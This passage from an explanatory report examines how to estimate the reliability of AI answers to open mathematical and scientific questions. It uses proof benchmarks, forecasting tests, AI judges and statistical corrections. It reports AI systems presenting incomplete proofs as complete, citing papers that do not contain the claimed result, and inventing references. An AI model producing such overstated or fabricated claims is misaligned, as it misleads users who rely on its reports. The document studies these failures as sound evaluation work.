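A referee who was unsure whether to choose minor or major revisions had to judge whether an expert could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix. The top two grades counted as a pass.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
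| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 (44%) passed. Momus's result may understate its ability, because its developers found signs that a technical fault had corrupted parts of its run.

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research mathematics, warns against reading this as a 70% success rate, since no single system solved all seven. Someone with all four systems would also need to know which solution to believe. On problem 5, which concerns random processes, ProofCouncil's solution was flawless and used a novel approach, different from the human one. The referees rejected the other three solutions, including one from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that was presented as a complete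 proof.

The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and were vague about the hardest ones. Some solutions said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro said that an earlier paper contained a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, and then derived its answer from that theorem. Its solution to problem 5 cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (with exceptions of zero probability). Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error. Spot checks would often miss the errors in such proofs, because most of the steps are correct.

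The grades are somewhat uncertain. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that some solutions were on the border of passing, and that the referees met for two days, whereas journals usually take half a year or more to review a proof. For problem 3, even the human solution was incomplete. The problem asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and the contributors had proved it only for extremely small ones. ProofCouncil passed by proving it for a different family of values and ruling out others, so the answer counted as "correct" was valid but partial.

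### The first and third batches

The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. The organizers published ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and then released the human solutions. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten problems in the organizers' own trials, and two of the proofs were correct. One of those two problems already had a nearly identical proof in the literature.

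OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the problems, and its chief scientist said that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) named five such proofs. OpenAI had thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI also said that its staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems chosen the best of several attempts. So even if all five proofs are correct, they don't show how often the model succeeds when working alone.

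The third batch, in October 2026, had ten new problems whose human proofs were at most 12 pages long. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. A score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra, with one prompt per problem, solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other systems' totals as four problems for a harness called MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege, and none for Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

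Siege declined to submit answers to five of the problems, and three of its five submissions (60%) were correct. GPT-6 Astra attempted every problem and got 70% right. Declining the hard problems should raise the share of correct answers, but five submissions are too few to show whether Siege chose well. MerLean's result is more surprising, because First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's base models, and Astra did better on its own. A success rate can therefore depend on the software around a model, as well as on the model and the prompt.

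First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's increase apparently counts problem 6 as a June success, although it had submitted nothing for that problem. The comparison also can't show whether the systems were better or the problems were easier. In October, both systems used newer models, the problems were new and the scoring had changed. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches for these reasons.

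With only ten problems, chance can also affect the score a lot. If the problems were a random sample from a large pool, a score of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at the 95% confidence level. The gap between nine and seven could easily be luck. Using more problems would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't make the sample representative of open questions.

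Larger sets exist in fields where answers are quicker to check. *TheoPhysEval* is a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each take a leading expert almost a day, according to the Russian-language news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. But the problems call for known methods rather than new discoveries, so a 98% success rate is weak evidence of reliability on open questions.

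*TheoPhysEval* (2026) reports that the physicists first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra was right in every one of those cases. Even an expert's answer key can therefore make a system look less reliable than it is. Errors that make the system look more reliable are harder to find. If testers recheck the key only where the system disagrees with it, they will miss any case where both made the same mistake, and the corrections can only raise the system's score.

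### Questions settled after the training cutoff

Unpublished problems are scarce, and each one stops being a safe substitute for an open question once its solution becomes public. Testers can get more questions by waiting for other people to settle open ones. If a model's training data end in April and someone proves a conjecture in June, the model can't have learned the proof in training. The testers still have to keep it from finding the proof on the web.

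Establishing that a question was open on a given date is harder than it sounds. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, excluded some from its count of successes because someone had already resolved them by the model's cutoff. In two other cases, the researchers accidentally wrote a weaker statement than they meant. The model solved the problems as written, but the researchers counted both as failures.

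A common check for leaked answers is to compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), for example, divides 398 problems in theoretical computer science this way. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles written by people, includes 254 posted since May 2026, after the cutoff of six of the nine models tested, but its evaluation set contains only 56 of them. *Puzzling-Bench* calls the comparison useful but not decisive, because a drop in accuracy after the cutoff could mean either that the model had seen the older puzzles or that the newer ones are harder.

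Waiting also selects for questions that someone was able to settle. Suppose 100 questions were open at the cutoff and mathematicians have since settled 20. A system that gets 10 of those 20 right has a 50% success rate on them. Its success rate on all 100 could be anything from 10% to 90%, because the other 80 are still unsettled. The true figure is probably below 50%, since people tend to settle the easier questions first, but we can't tell from the test how far below.

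### Forecasting questions

Questions about future events avoid some of these difficulties. Nobody knows the answer when the system responds, so it can't have leaked into the training data, and testers can check the response on a known date. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) gave this as a reason for launching a continuous test of AI forecasters. At the time, its professional human forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, but it projected that AI systems could overtake them by mid-2027.

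The gap closed faster than that. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, on September 5, 2026, and that others came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Parity here means a difference too small to distinguish statistically, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). That article, whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, treats the tournament results as weaker evidence, closer to exhibition matches than to a strict comparison.

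Matching good human forecasters shows only how a system compares with them. How much to trust its forecast of 70% depends on its calibration, which testers can measure once enough questions have resolved. They can get results sooner by giving the system only the information available before a past event and asking it to predict the outcome, provided that the underlying model didn't learn the outcome in training.

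Good results on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to other kinds. A conditional question asks how likely something is if something else happens first, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Their results on ordinary questions would therefore have been a misleading guide to how well they answered conditional ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement but had no current measurement.

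Questions about the distant future have a similar problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster gives a 7% chance that US respiratory infections will fall by half by 2040. Nobody can check this for 14 years, and the forecast came with a warning that the data may not be good enough to settle it even then. If infections don't halve, that result will fit a forecast of 1% or 20% almost as well. Any confidence in the 7% has to come from the system's record on questions that resolved within months, and that record would not show errors that take years to build up.

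### Carrying a success rate over to harder questions

A success rate from stand-ins can transfer even if the open questions are harder on average. Testers can sort the stand-ins by difficulty, measure the success rate at each level, and reweight the results to match the open questions. If $r_k$ is the success rate on stand-ins at level $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of open questions at that level, then

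$$\text{estimated base rate} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

This assumes that the system is as likely to answer an open question correctly as it is to answer a stand-in question of the same difficulty correctly. Suppose it correctly answers 80% of easy questions, 40% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones.

| Difficulty | Success rate | Share of the test | Share of the open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 50% | 0% |
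| Medium | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard | 5% | 20% | 90% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **53%** | **8.5%** |

The system's accuracy at each level is the same in both columns, and only the mix of questions differs. Someone who assumed that the 53% base rate still applied would expect an answer passed by the 90/90 checker to be correct about 91% of the time. At a base rate of 8.5%, it would be correct only about 46% of the time.

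The same system's results can differ widely between sets of problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten First Proof problems but only two of the 68 open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's set, where it also had to write its proofs in Lean. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *RMA* that their research agent solved eight of ten problems in each of the first two First Proof batches, but 42.5% of SOOHAK Challenge Hard, another set of research problems.

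Reweighting works only if the testers can judge an open question's level of difficulty, and human effort is a poor guide to it. The contributors of problem 6 in First Proof's second batch worked seriously for four or five months on the project it came from, but both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness solved it flawlessly. Problem 4 took its contributor about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. The contributors of problem 8 guessed that a sufficiently advanced AI system had a 40% to 50% chance of verifying the last step, and none of the four systems did. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best on problems resembling results already in the literature. That resemblance may matter more than how long people took.

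Stand-ins also differ from open questions in ways that a difficulty level doesn't capture. Every First Proof problem has a short human proof, whereas an open question may have only a very long proof, or none. The wording of a stand-in can also reveal the correct answer, which isn't possible for an open conjecture because it might be false. Four of the ten problems in the second batch stated the result and asked only for a proof. When a problem didn't state the result, Momus twice tried to prove the wrong answer.

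Some open questions are harder than any stand-in, so they have no measured success rate. Suppose 10% of the open questions are medium, 40% are hard, and the other half are harder than anything in the test. The medium and hard questions contribute 4% and 2% to the overall success rate, which would be 6% if the system solved none of the remaining half and 56% if it solved all of them. Assuming that success never rises with difficulty caps the rate on that half at 5%, the rate for hard questions, and narrows the overall range to between 6% and 8.5%. This assumption requires a scale of difficulty that fits the AI system, and the results for problems 4 and 6 show that the obvious human scale may not.

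Testers could instead extend the trend. The odds of success fall by a factor of 6 from easy to medium and by a factor of about 13 from medium to hard. If they fall by another factor of 6 at the next level, the success rate there is about 0.9%, and the 90/90 checker's precision on those questions is about 7%. If they fall by a factor of 13, the success rate is about 0.4% and the precision about 4%. The measured results are also consistent with a success rate of zero, or with one well above the trend if the next model has a new ability.

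One question beyond the stand-ins is the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed in October to have a 1,147-page proof of part of the problem, and that the company has not released the proof. The longest human proofs in First Proof's third batch ran to 12 pages. A system that makes one serious error every hundred pages could do very well on First Proof and still almost never produce a correct 1,147-page proof.

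### The experimenter's regress

Relying on stand-ins raises an old problem in the philosophy of science. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins discussed the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminum bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To know who was right, they needed to know which detectors worked. But to know that, they needed to know whether there were waves to detect, which was the point in dispute. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that scientists escape it through social negotiation over whose work to believe, because experiments alone can't settle the matter.

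The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that physicists can calibrate a detector with a surrogate signal, which they produce themselves and whose properties they know. Weber's critics had done this by feeding pulses of known energy into their bars, and their method of analysis detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber could answer that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his method would detect better. But the critics had also applied his method to their own data and still found no waves.

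Collins had already pointed out that calibration assumes the surrogate affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown signal. Franklin's reply still depends on this assumption, but it shows that scientists can have good reasons for accepting it in a particular case and can test some of the ways it might fail.

For AI answers, the stand-in questions serve as the surrogate signals. Without them, a user who learns which answers are right only from the system reasons in a circle, like Roxanne with her fuel gauge. Having the system check its own work may not help. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research, describes "circular self-verification", in which an agent's check depends on the same wrong assumption as its answer, so it cannot reveal the mistake. First Proof avoids this circularity because mathematicians had proved the results before any system saw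 them.

But the surrogates are weaker here than in Weber's case. Physicists understood how a metal bar responds to energy, so they could say which differences between a pulse and a wave ought to matter. Testers have no comparable theory of which differences between a solved problem and an open one affect a language model's performance. They also can't freely make questions harder, as physicists could make pulses fainter, because someone has to know the answer. They can build some hard questions by starting from the answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, but such a question has little in common with an open conjecture.

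Franklin's reply therefore works well for open questions that closely resemble the stand-ins, such as a minor result of the kind that First Proof collects, and gets weaker as the questions become harder or less familiar. The *TheoPhysEval* results show another way to avoid the circularity. When Astra and the physicists disagreed, the physicists rechecked their calculations and found the mistakes, so settling the disagreement didn't depend on Astra's past record or the physicists' authority. This is possible only when people can follow the work, and a 1,147-page proof may be close to the limit of what they can follow.

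## Correcting for the errors of a checker

Testers can run a checker on the open answers and adjust the pass rate to account for the checker's errors, instead of carrying over a success rate from stand-in questions. They still need questions with known answers to measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity, so they have to assume that both stay the same on the open questions.

### Working back from the pass rate

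Let $q$ be the pass rate, the share of all the answers that the checker passes. The formula used earlier to compare two systems gives

$$q = (1-t) + b(s+t-1)$$

Subtracting $1-t$ from both sides and dividing by $s+t-1$ gives the base rate:

$$b = \frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

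Suppose a checker with 90% sensitivity passes 150 of 1,000 answers, so $q$ is 15%. The estimate then depends on the specificity.

| Specificity | Wrong answers that pass | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44 | about 12% | about 71% |
| 90% | 94 | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| 85% | 150 | 0% | 0% |

A checker with a specificity of 85% would pass 150 of 1,000 answers even if all of them were wrong, so the pass rate is no evidence that any are correct. At a specificity of 80%, the formula gives a base rate of −7%. A clearly negative result means that the assumed error rates don't hold for these answers.

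Sensitivity matters much less than specificity when the base rate is low. If specificity stays at 90% and sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the estimated base rate rises only from 6.25% to 8.3%, and precision from 37.5% to 39%. A small error in specificity moves the estimate $(1-b)/b$ times as far as an equal error in sensitivity, where $b$ is the base rate. This ratio is 15 at a base rate of 6.25% and 99 at 1%.

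A precise estimate of the base rate requires testing the checker's specificity on many known wrong answers. If testers give the checker 100 such answers and it rejects 90, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 83% to 94%. If it then passes 15% of the answers being assessed, the base rate could be anything from zero to about 11%. To estimate the base rate to within one percentage point, the testers would need about 4,700 known wrong answers.

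A weak checker makes the problem worse because the formula divides by $s+t-1$, a measure of test quality called Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. For a checker with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, J is 0.1, so a one-point error in the pass rate moves the estimated base rate by ten points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. An AI judge compared 65,704 pairs of comments. In a test against known labels, it had recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 are consistent with a specificity anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The test included no pairs of comments from two human reviewers, and the paper calls the assumption that the same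 error rates apply to them "plausible but untested".

### The base rate that a pass would need

Someone who can't estimate the base rate can turn the question around and ask how high it would have to be for a pass to be trustworthy. This is reverse Bayes, an approach that the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1950. The user chooses a target precision and divides its odds by the likelihood ratio of a pass:

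$$\text{required prior odds} = \frac{\text{target odds}}{s/(1-t)}$$

Suppose a user wants 90% of the answers that pass a checker to be correct, which is odds of 9 to 1. A checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the prior odds must be at least even, which means a base rate of at least 50%. With the same sensitivity, the required base rate falls to about 9% if specificity is 99%, and to about 1% if it is 99.9%.

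She then only has to judge whether the actual base rate is above the required one. If the required rate is 50%, the actual rate is clearly too low for Erdős problems, where success rates of 1% to 2% have occurred. The comparison is less clear for short research problems like those in First Proof, where 44% of the solutions passed expert review in June 2026.

The pass rate can help with this judgment because it sets an upper limit on the base rate. Correct answers that pass can't outnumber all the answers that pass, so $b$ is at most $q/s$. With a pass rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 90%, no more than about 17% of the answers are correct. To reach 90% precision at that pass rate, the checker would need a specificity of at least 98%.

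Reverse Bayes still depends on the checker's likelihood ratio. If the checker passes a larger share of wrong answers on the open questions than it did in the test, the calculated required base rate will be too low, and the user will trust some passed answers that she shouldn't.

### Checking unsolved questions: UQ

UQ, the set of 500 unsolved Stack Exchange questions, allows a rough test of these corrections, because people later checked some of the answers. Nie and colleagues first filtered questions by age and popularity, which left 33,916. Their AI models cut these to 7,685, and people picked the final 500. In the AI stage, one model attempted each question and another assessed the question and the attempt. A question stayed in if it was clear, was solvable in principle and had an objective answer, and if the estimated chance was at most 40% that the attempt was correct and at most 70%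 that experts could solve the question. Most of the remaining questions were scientific or mathematical, but some were about history or science fiction.

Nie and colleagues built their checkers from three kinds of prompt. The first asks a model whether the answer is correct and complete, and the second asks it to look for errors of fact or logic. The third asks it to guess the question from the answer and compare the guess with the real question, to catch answers that don't address the question. They repeated prompts, asked models to reconsider, and combined the verdicts by majority or by requiring unanimity. Their main checker uses all three prompts in turn, three times each, and an answer has to pass every time.

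The table compares several of these checkers on Humanity's Last Exam, where about 13% of the AI answers were correct. The false pass rates and likelihood ratios follow from the accuracy, precision and sensitivity that Nie and colleagues report.

| Checker | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 13% | 1.0 |
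| o3, one simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% | 1.8 |
| o3, five identical checks, all must pass | 14% | 6% | 26% | 2.4 |
| o3, main checker | 34% | 11% | 31% | 3.0 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both must pass | 25% | 6% | 40% | 4.5 |

With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed correct and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so its passes were uninformative. Stricter checkers did better, but mostly by failing more answers of both kinds. Repeating each prompt in the main checker five times instead of three lowered its precision from 31% to 26%, because the extra repeats removed a larger share of the correct answers that had passed than of the wrong ones. Even with the best combination, the base rate would have to be about 67% for 90% of passed answers to be correct.

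Nie and colleagues also tried to test whether the checkers' performance carries over from the exam to unsolved questions. They used 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers but otherwise met the same criteria as the unsolved ones, and the pattern of accuracy was similar to that on the exam. This is the right kind of test, but 30 questions are too few to detect a change in specificity from, say, 89% to 95%.

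The main checker passed so few of some systems' answers to the unsolved questions that its error rates from the exam can't hold for those answers. The table shows what the Rogan–Gladen formula gives for five systems if testers use those error rates anyway.

| Answering system | Answers passed, of 500 | Estimated base rate | Confirmed correct, of those people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 (15%) | 16% | 4 of 46 |
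| o3 | 44 (8.8%) | −11% | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 (5%) | −28% | 3 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 25 (5%) | −28% | 2 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 (2.2%) | −40% | 1 of 5 |

The correction gives a possible base rate only for o3-pro. The same error rates imply that about 36% of o3-pro's passed answers were correct, but people confirmed only 9% of those they checked. The estimate seems too high, even allowing for wrong answers being easier to check.

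The checker's specificity probably also differed between systems. People rejected 42 of the 46 passing answers they checked from o3-pro, so at least 42 of its 500 answers were wrong but passed. For Gemini, at most 22 wrong answers passed, because only 25 answers passed in total and people confirmed three of them. Unless about half of Gemini's answers were correct, the checker was more likely to pass a wrong answer from o3-pro than one from Gemini. This might be because the checker runs on o3, which is also an OpenAI model, although it showed no significant bias towards OpenAI's models on the exam.

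A common error in the passed answers was citing references that don't exist. The checker missed these fake references because it used models that reason about the text instead of models that specialize in searching the web. Six of the ten questions with confirmed answers were in mathematics, and the others concerned physics, programming, statistics and old computers. On the 25 questions that had drawn the most interest from Stack Exchange users, four answers passed. People checked three of those answers and found all three wrong.

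### How often AI judges are wrong

Newer judges also make many more errors without an answer key. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is. They computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, which used the same small model but looked up information differently, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. AI judges then graded the answers with the answer key, with relevant passages from papers, or with neither.

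| Judge | What it had besides the question and answer | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Passages from papers | 66.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 83.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Passages from papers | 59.1% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 58.9% | 45.7% |

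Passages helped Claude very little, because a few excerpts can't confirm a statistic that comes from hundreds of papers. With the passages, Claude passed 20.8% of the answers, close to the true rate of 20.4%. But it failed a third of the correct answers and happened to pass a similar number of incorrect ones. A pass rate can therefore look accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

The error rates also depended on which system had written the answer. Without the key, Claude passed 46.6% of the wrong answers from the one system that could query the database directly, compared with 6% to 11% for systems that searched only text. It passed 66.4% of the database system's answers overall, when 52.6% were correct. Correcting that pass rate with Claude's average error rates from the table would give an estimate of 95% correct. This is much less accurate than the uncorrected rate because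 wrong answers based on database queries were far more convincing than the average wrong answer.

Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B and a smaller Qwen model both gave the top rank to a system that looked nothing up and was right only 4.2% of the time. So comparing two systems by pass rate works if the checker treats both alike, but can fail badly otherwise.

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that, without a reference answer, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human graders. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.919 for a judge with the reference answer, and 0.645 with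 neither the reference nor relevant background knowledge. This reduces Youden's J from 0.84 to 0.29, so the same error in the pass rate would distort the estimated base rate about three times as much.

Giving a checker a reference answer doesn't remove every error, but the remaining errors can be less harmful. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions passed only about 3% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and failed 15% of the correct ones, often because those answers were not specific enough.

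*No Free Labels* (2025) found that, without a reference answer, judges agreed closely with human experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Their judgments may therefore be unreliable on open questions, which they usually can't answer. Testing a judge on easier questions would also overstate its reliability.

AI judges can misgrade proofs even though the argument is on the page. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with experts on 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems, with each solution scored from 0 to 7. With no other material, o3 scored the solutions 0.9 points too high on average, and its average error in either direction was 1.7 points. With a human solution and a marking scheme for each problem, the average error fell to about 1 point and o3 no longer tended to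 score too high.

The reference solution and the marking scheme based on it mattered most for bad proofs. Without them, o3 overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by 1.7 points on average. Ma and colleagues think that a judge without a reference solution can't tell how much progress a proof has made. An open problem has neither, and most attempted proofs may be bad.

Their best judge, ProofGrader, gives o3 the solution and marking scheme and takes the median of five scores. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five scores were off by two points or more. When the scores were too high, ProofGrader had often given a proof points for following the structure of the marking scheme or using sophisticated methods, even though its central claims were false. It had also treated fatal errors, such as reducing the problem to a simpler one that is not equivalent, as small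 gaps in the explanation. When the scores were too low, it had often deducted too much for an early mistake in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice, or required proof of trivial steps.

### Auditing a random sample

Testers can measure precision directly by having experts grade a random sample of the answers that the checker passed, since those are the answers people will use. Testers then don't need to know the base rate or the checker's error rates, but they do need experts who can tell whether an answer to an open question is correct.

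If the experts find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. When a share $e$ of the answers are wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-e)^n$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$. So if 60 audited answers are all correct, the error rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 answers with no errors. One error in the sample of 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

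The rule assumes that experts notice every error. If they notice only four out of five, the limit for 60 answers in which they find no errors is about 6% instead of 5%. This adjustment is small, but it requires knowing how often experts miss errors.

The sample also has to be random, which is hard to achieve if some answers are too difficult to check. People checked the passed answers to 91 UQ questions and confirmed them for 10, but these 91 were the questions they managed to check, not a random sample. If the sample had been random, the true share of correct answers would probably be between 5% and 19%. Without any assumption about the other 53 questions, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if all of their answers are wrong, to 44%, if all are correct.

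### Combining an audit with a checker

Expert grades are expensive, while a judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Experts grade a random sample, the judge grades every answer, and the judge's verdicts correct for the luck of the draw in the experts' sample. A version called PPI++ uses the formula

$$\text{estimate} = \text{experts' pass rate on the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's pass rate on all answers} - \text{judge's pass rate on the sample})$$

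where $\lambda$ is a weight that reflects how informative the judge is.

Suppose the judge passes 15% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade a random 200 and find 14 correct, or 7%, while the judge passes 32 of the same 200, or 16%. The sample seems to contain slightly more correct answers than the whole set, so the estimate should be slightly lower than the experts' 7%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 7% + 15% − 16% = 6%.

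Giving the judge full weight ($\lambda = 1$) can make the estimate less precise than using the experts' sample alone. With the 90/90 judge and a true base rate of 6.25%, the experts' sample alone has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Full weight increases the margin to 4.3 points, because most of the judge's passes are false and add noise. The best weight is about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 6.6% and a margin of 2.8 points. Having experts grade about 40% more answers would reduce the margin by the same amount.

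If the samples are random and the expert grades are correct, the estimate is right on average even with a terrible judge; a bad judge only makes it less precise. The Rogan–Gladen formula lacks this guarantee, but it needs fewer expert grades when there are several systems to assess. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that testers can reuse one measurement of the judge for many answering systems if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Han and colleagues' results show how risky this reuse can be.

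Sometimes the question is only whether the error rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, developed a test for this. Experts grade a small random sample, which shows how often the judge is wrong. The testers then work out what share of all answers the judge would fail if the true error rate were exactly at the limit $\alpha$:

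$$\text{judge's fail rate at the limit} = (1-s) + \alpha(s+t-1)$$

Finally, they lower this figure to allow for sampling error, and they certify the system only if the judge fails a smaller share of its answers than the lowered figure.

For example, suppose the limit on the error rate is 25%, experts grade 100 answers and find 20 wrong, and the judge grades 10,000. If the 100 answers suggest a 90/90 judge, it would be expected to fail 30% of the answers when the error rate is exactly 25%. Keeping the chance of a wrong certificate to about 5% requires an allowance of 5 points, so the system passes only if the judge fails fewer than 25% of the answers, which corresponds to an error rate of about 19%.

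Nearly all of the allowance comes from having only 100 expert grades, so having the judge grade more answers would barely reduce it. If the testers knew the judge's error rates exactly, a system with an estimated error rate of up to 24% would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

They also worked out when the judge is worth using. By their condition, the 90/90 judge in this example does better than the expert grades alone if the true error rate is 20%, but worse if it is 15%. The expert grades alone would also do better at showing that more than 5% of the answers to a set of open questions are correct when the true figure is 10%.

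In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, the test kept wrong certificates to about the intended 5%. It beat expert grades alone only when the judge was good, and prediction-powered inference usually did better than the test. Feng and colleagues still prefer their test because it shows how the judge errs, which helps testers choose a judge. Their guarantee applies only if the experts' sample comes from the same answers as the judge's, so it does not cover testers who measure the judge on solved questions and then use it on open ones.

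### Choosing from many attempts

AI systems often make many attempts at a hard question and keep one that passes a check. This finds more correct answers, but it also gives wrong answers more chances to pass. If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers, and independently for each attempt, the probability that at least one of 20 wrong attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Suppose there are 100 open questions. The system can solve 10 of them, each with a 50% chance per attempt, and can't solve the other 90. The 90/90 checker assesses each attempt, and the system stops working on a question once an attempt passes.

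| Attempts allowed | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 20 | 9 | 80 | 10% |

The extra attempts double the number of correct answers but produce more than eight times as many wrong ones, nearly all of them on questions the system can't solve. A pass is also weaker evidence the later it comes. An answer that passes on the first attempt has a 32% chance of being correct, but one that first passes on the sixth has only about a 3% chance, because five failures suggest that the system can't solve the question. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models the same effect and finds that, after enough failed attempts, the next one is more likely to produce a false pass than a correct solution.

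Independence is a strong assumption. If the system gave the same wrong answer every time and the checker always treated it the same way, 20 attempts would be no more likely to produce a false pass than one. Real systems are probably somewhere between this case and full independence. In UQ, the checker passed an answer from o3-pro on 15% of the questions, and an answer from at least one of the eight systems on 29%.

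Checking the same answer many times helps only if the checker's mistakes are random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which repeated checking lowers precision. The base rate is 40%, and a single check passes 90% of correct answers. Among the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and have a 75% chance of passing each check, while the other 40% have only a 5% chance. With one check, precision is 56%. With a majority vote over a very large number of checks, every convincing wrong answer passes, and precision falls to 50%.

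Mistakes that persist like this seem common. When Han and colleagues had Claude grade 300 answers again without the key, it gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time, although about 15% of its verdicts overall were wrong. Repeating the check would have corrected few of those errors.

Judges can select better from many attempts when they give more detailed scores. Ma and colleagues generated 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems and had different judges pick the best. The proofs chosen by a judge that could say only "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.5 out of 7. Those chosen by ProofGrader, which gives a more detailed score, averaged 4.1, and the best available proofs averaged 4.6. But ProofGrader had human solutions and marking schemes, which don't exist for an open problem.

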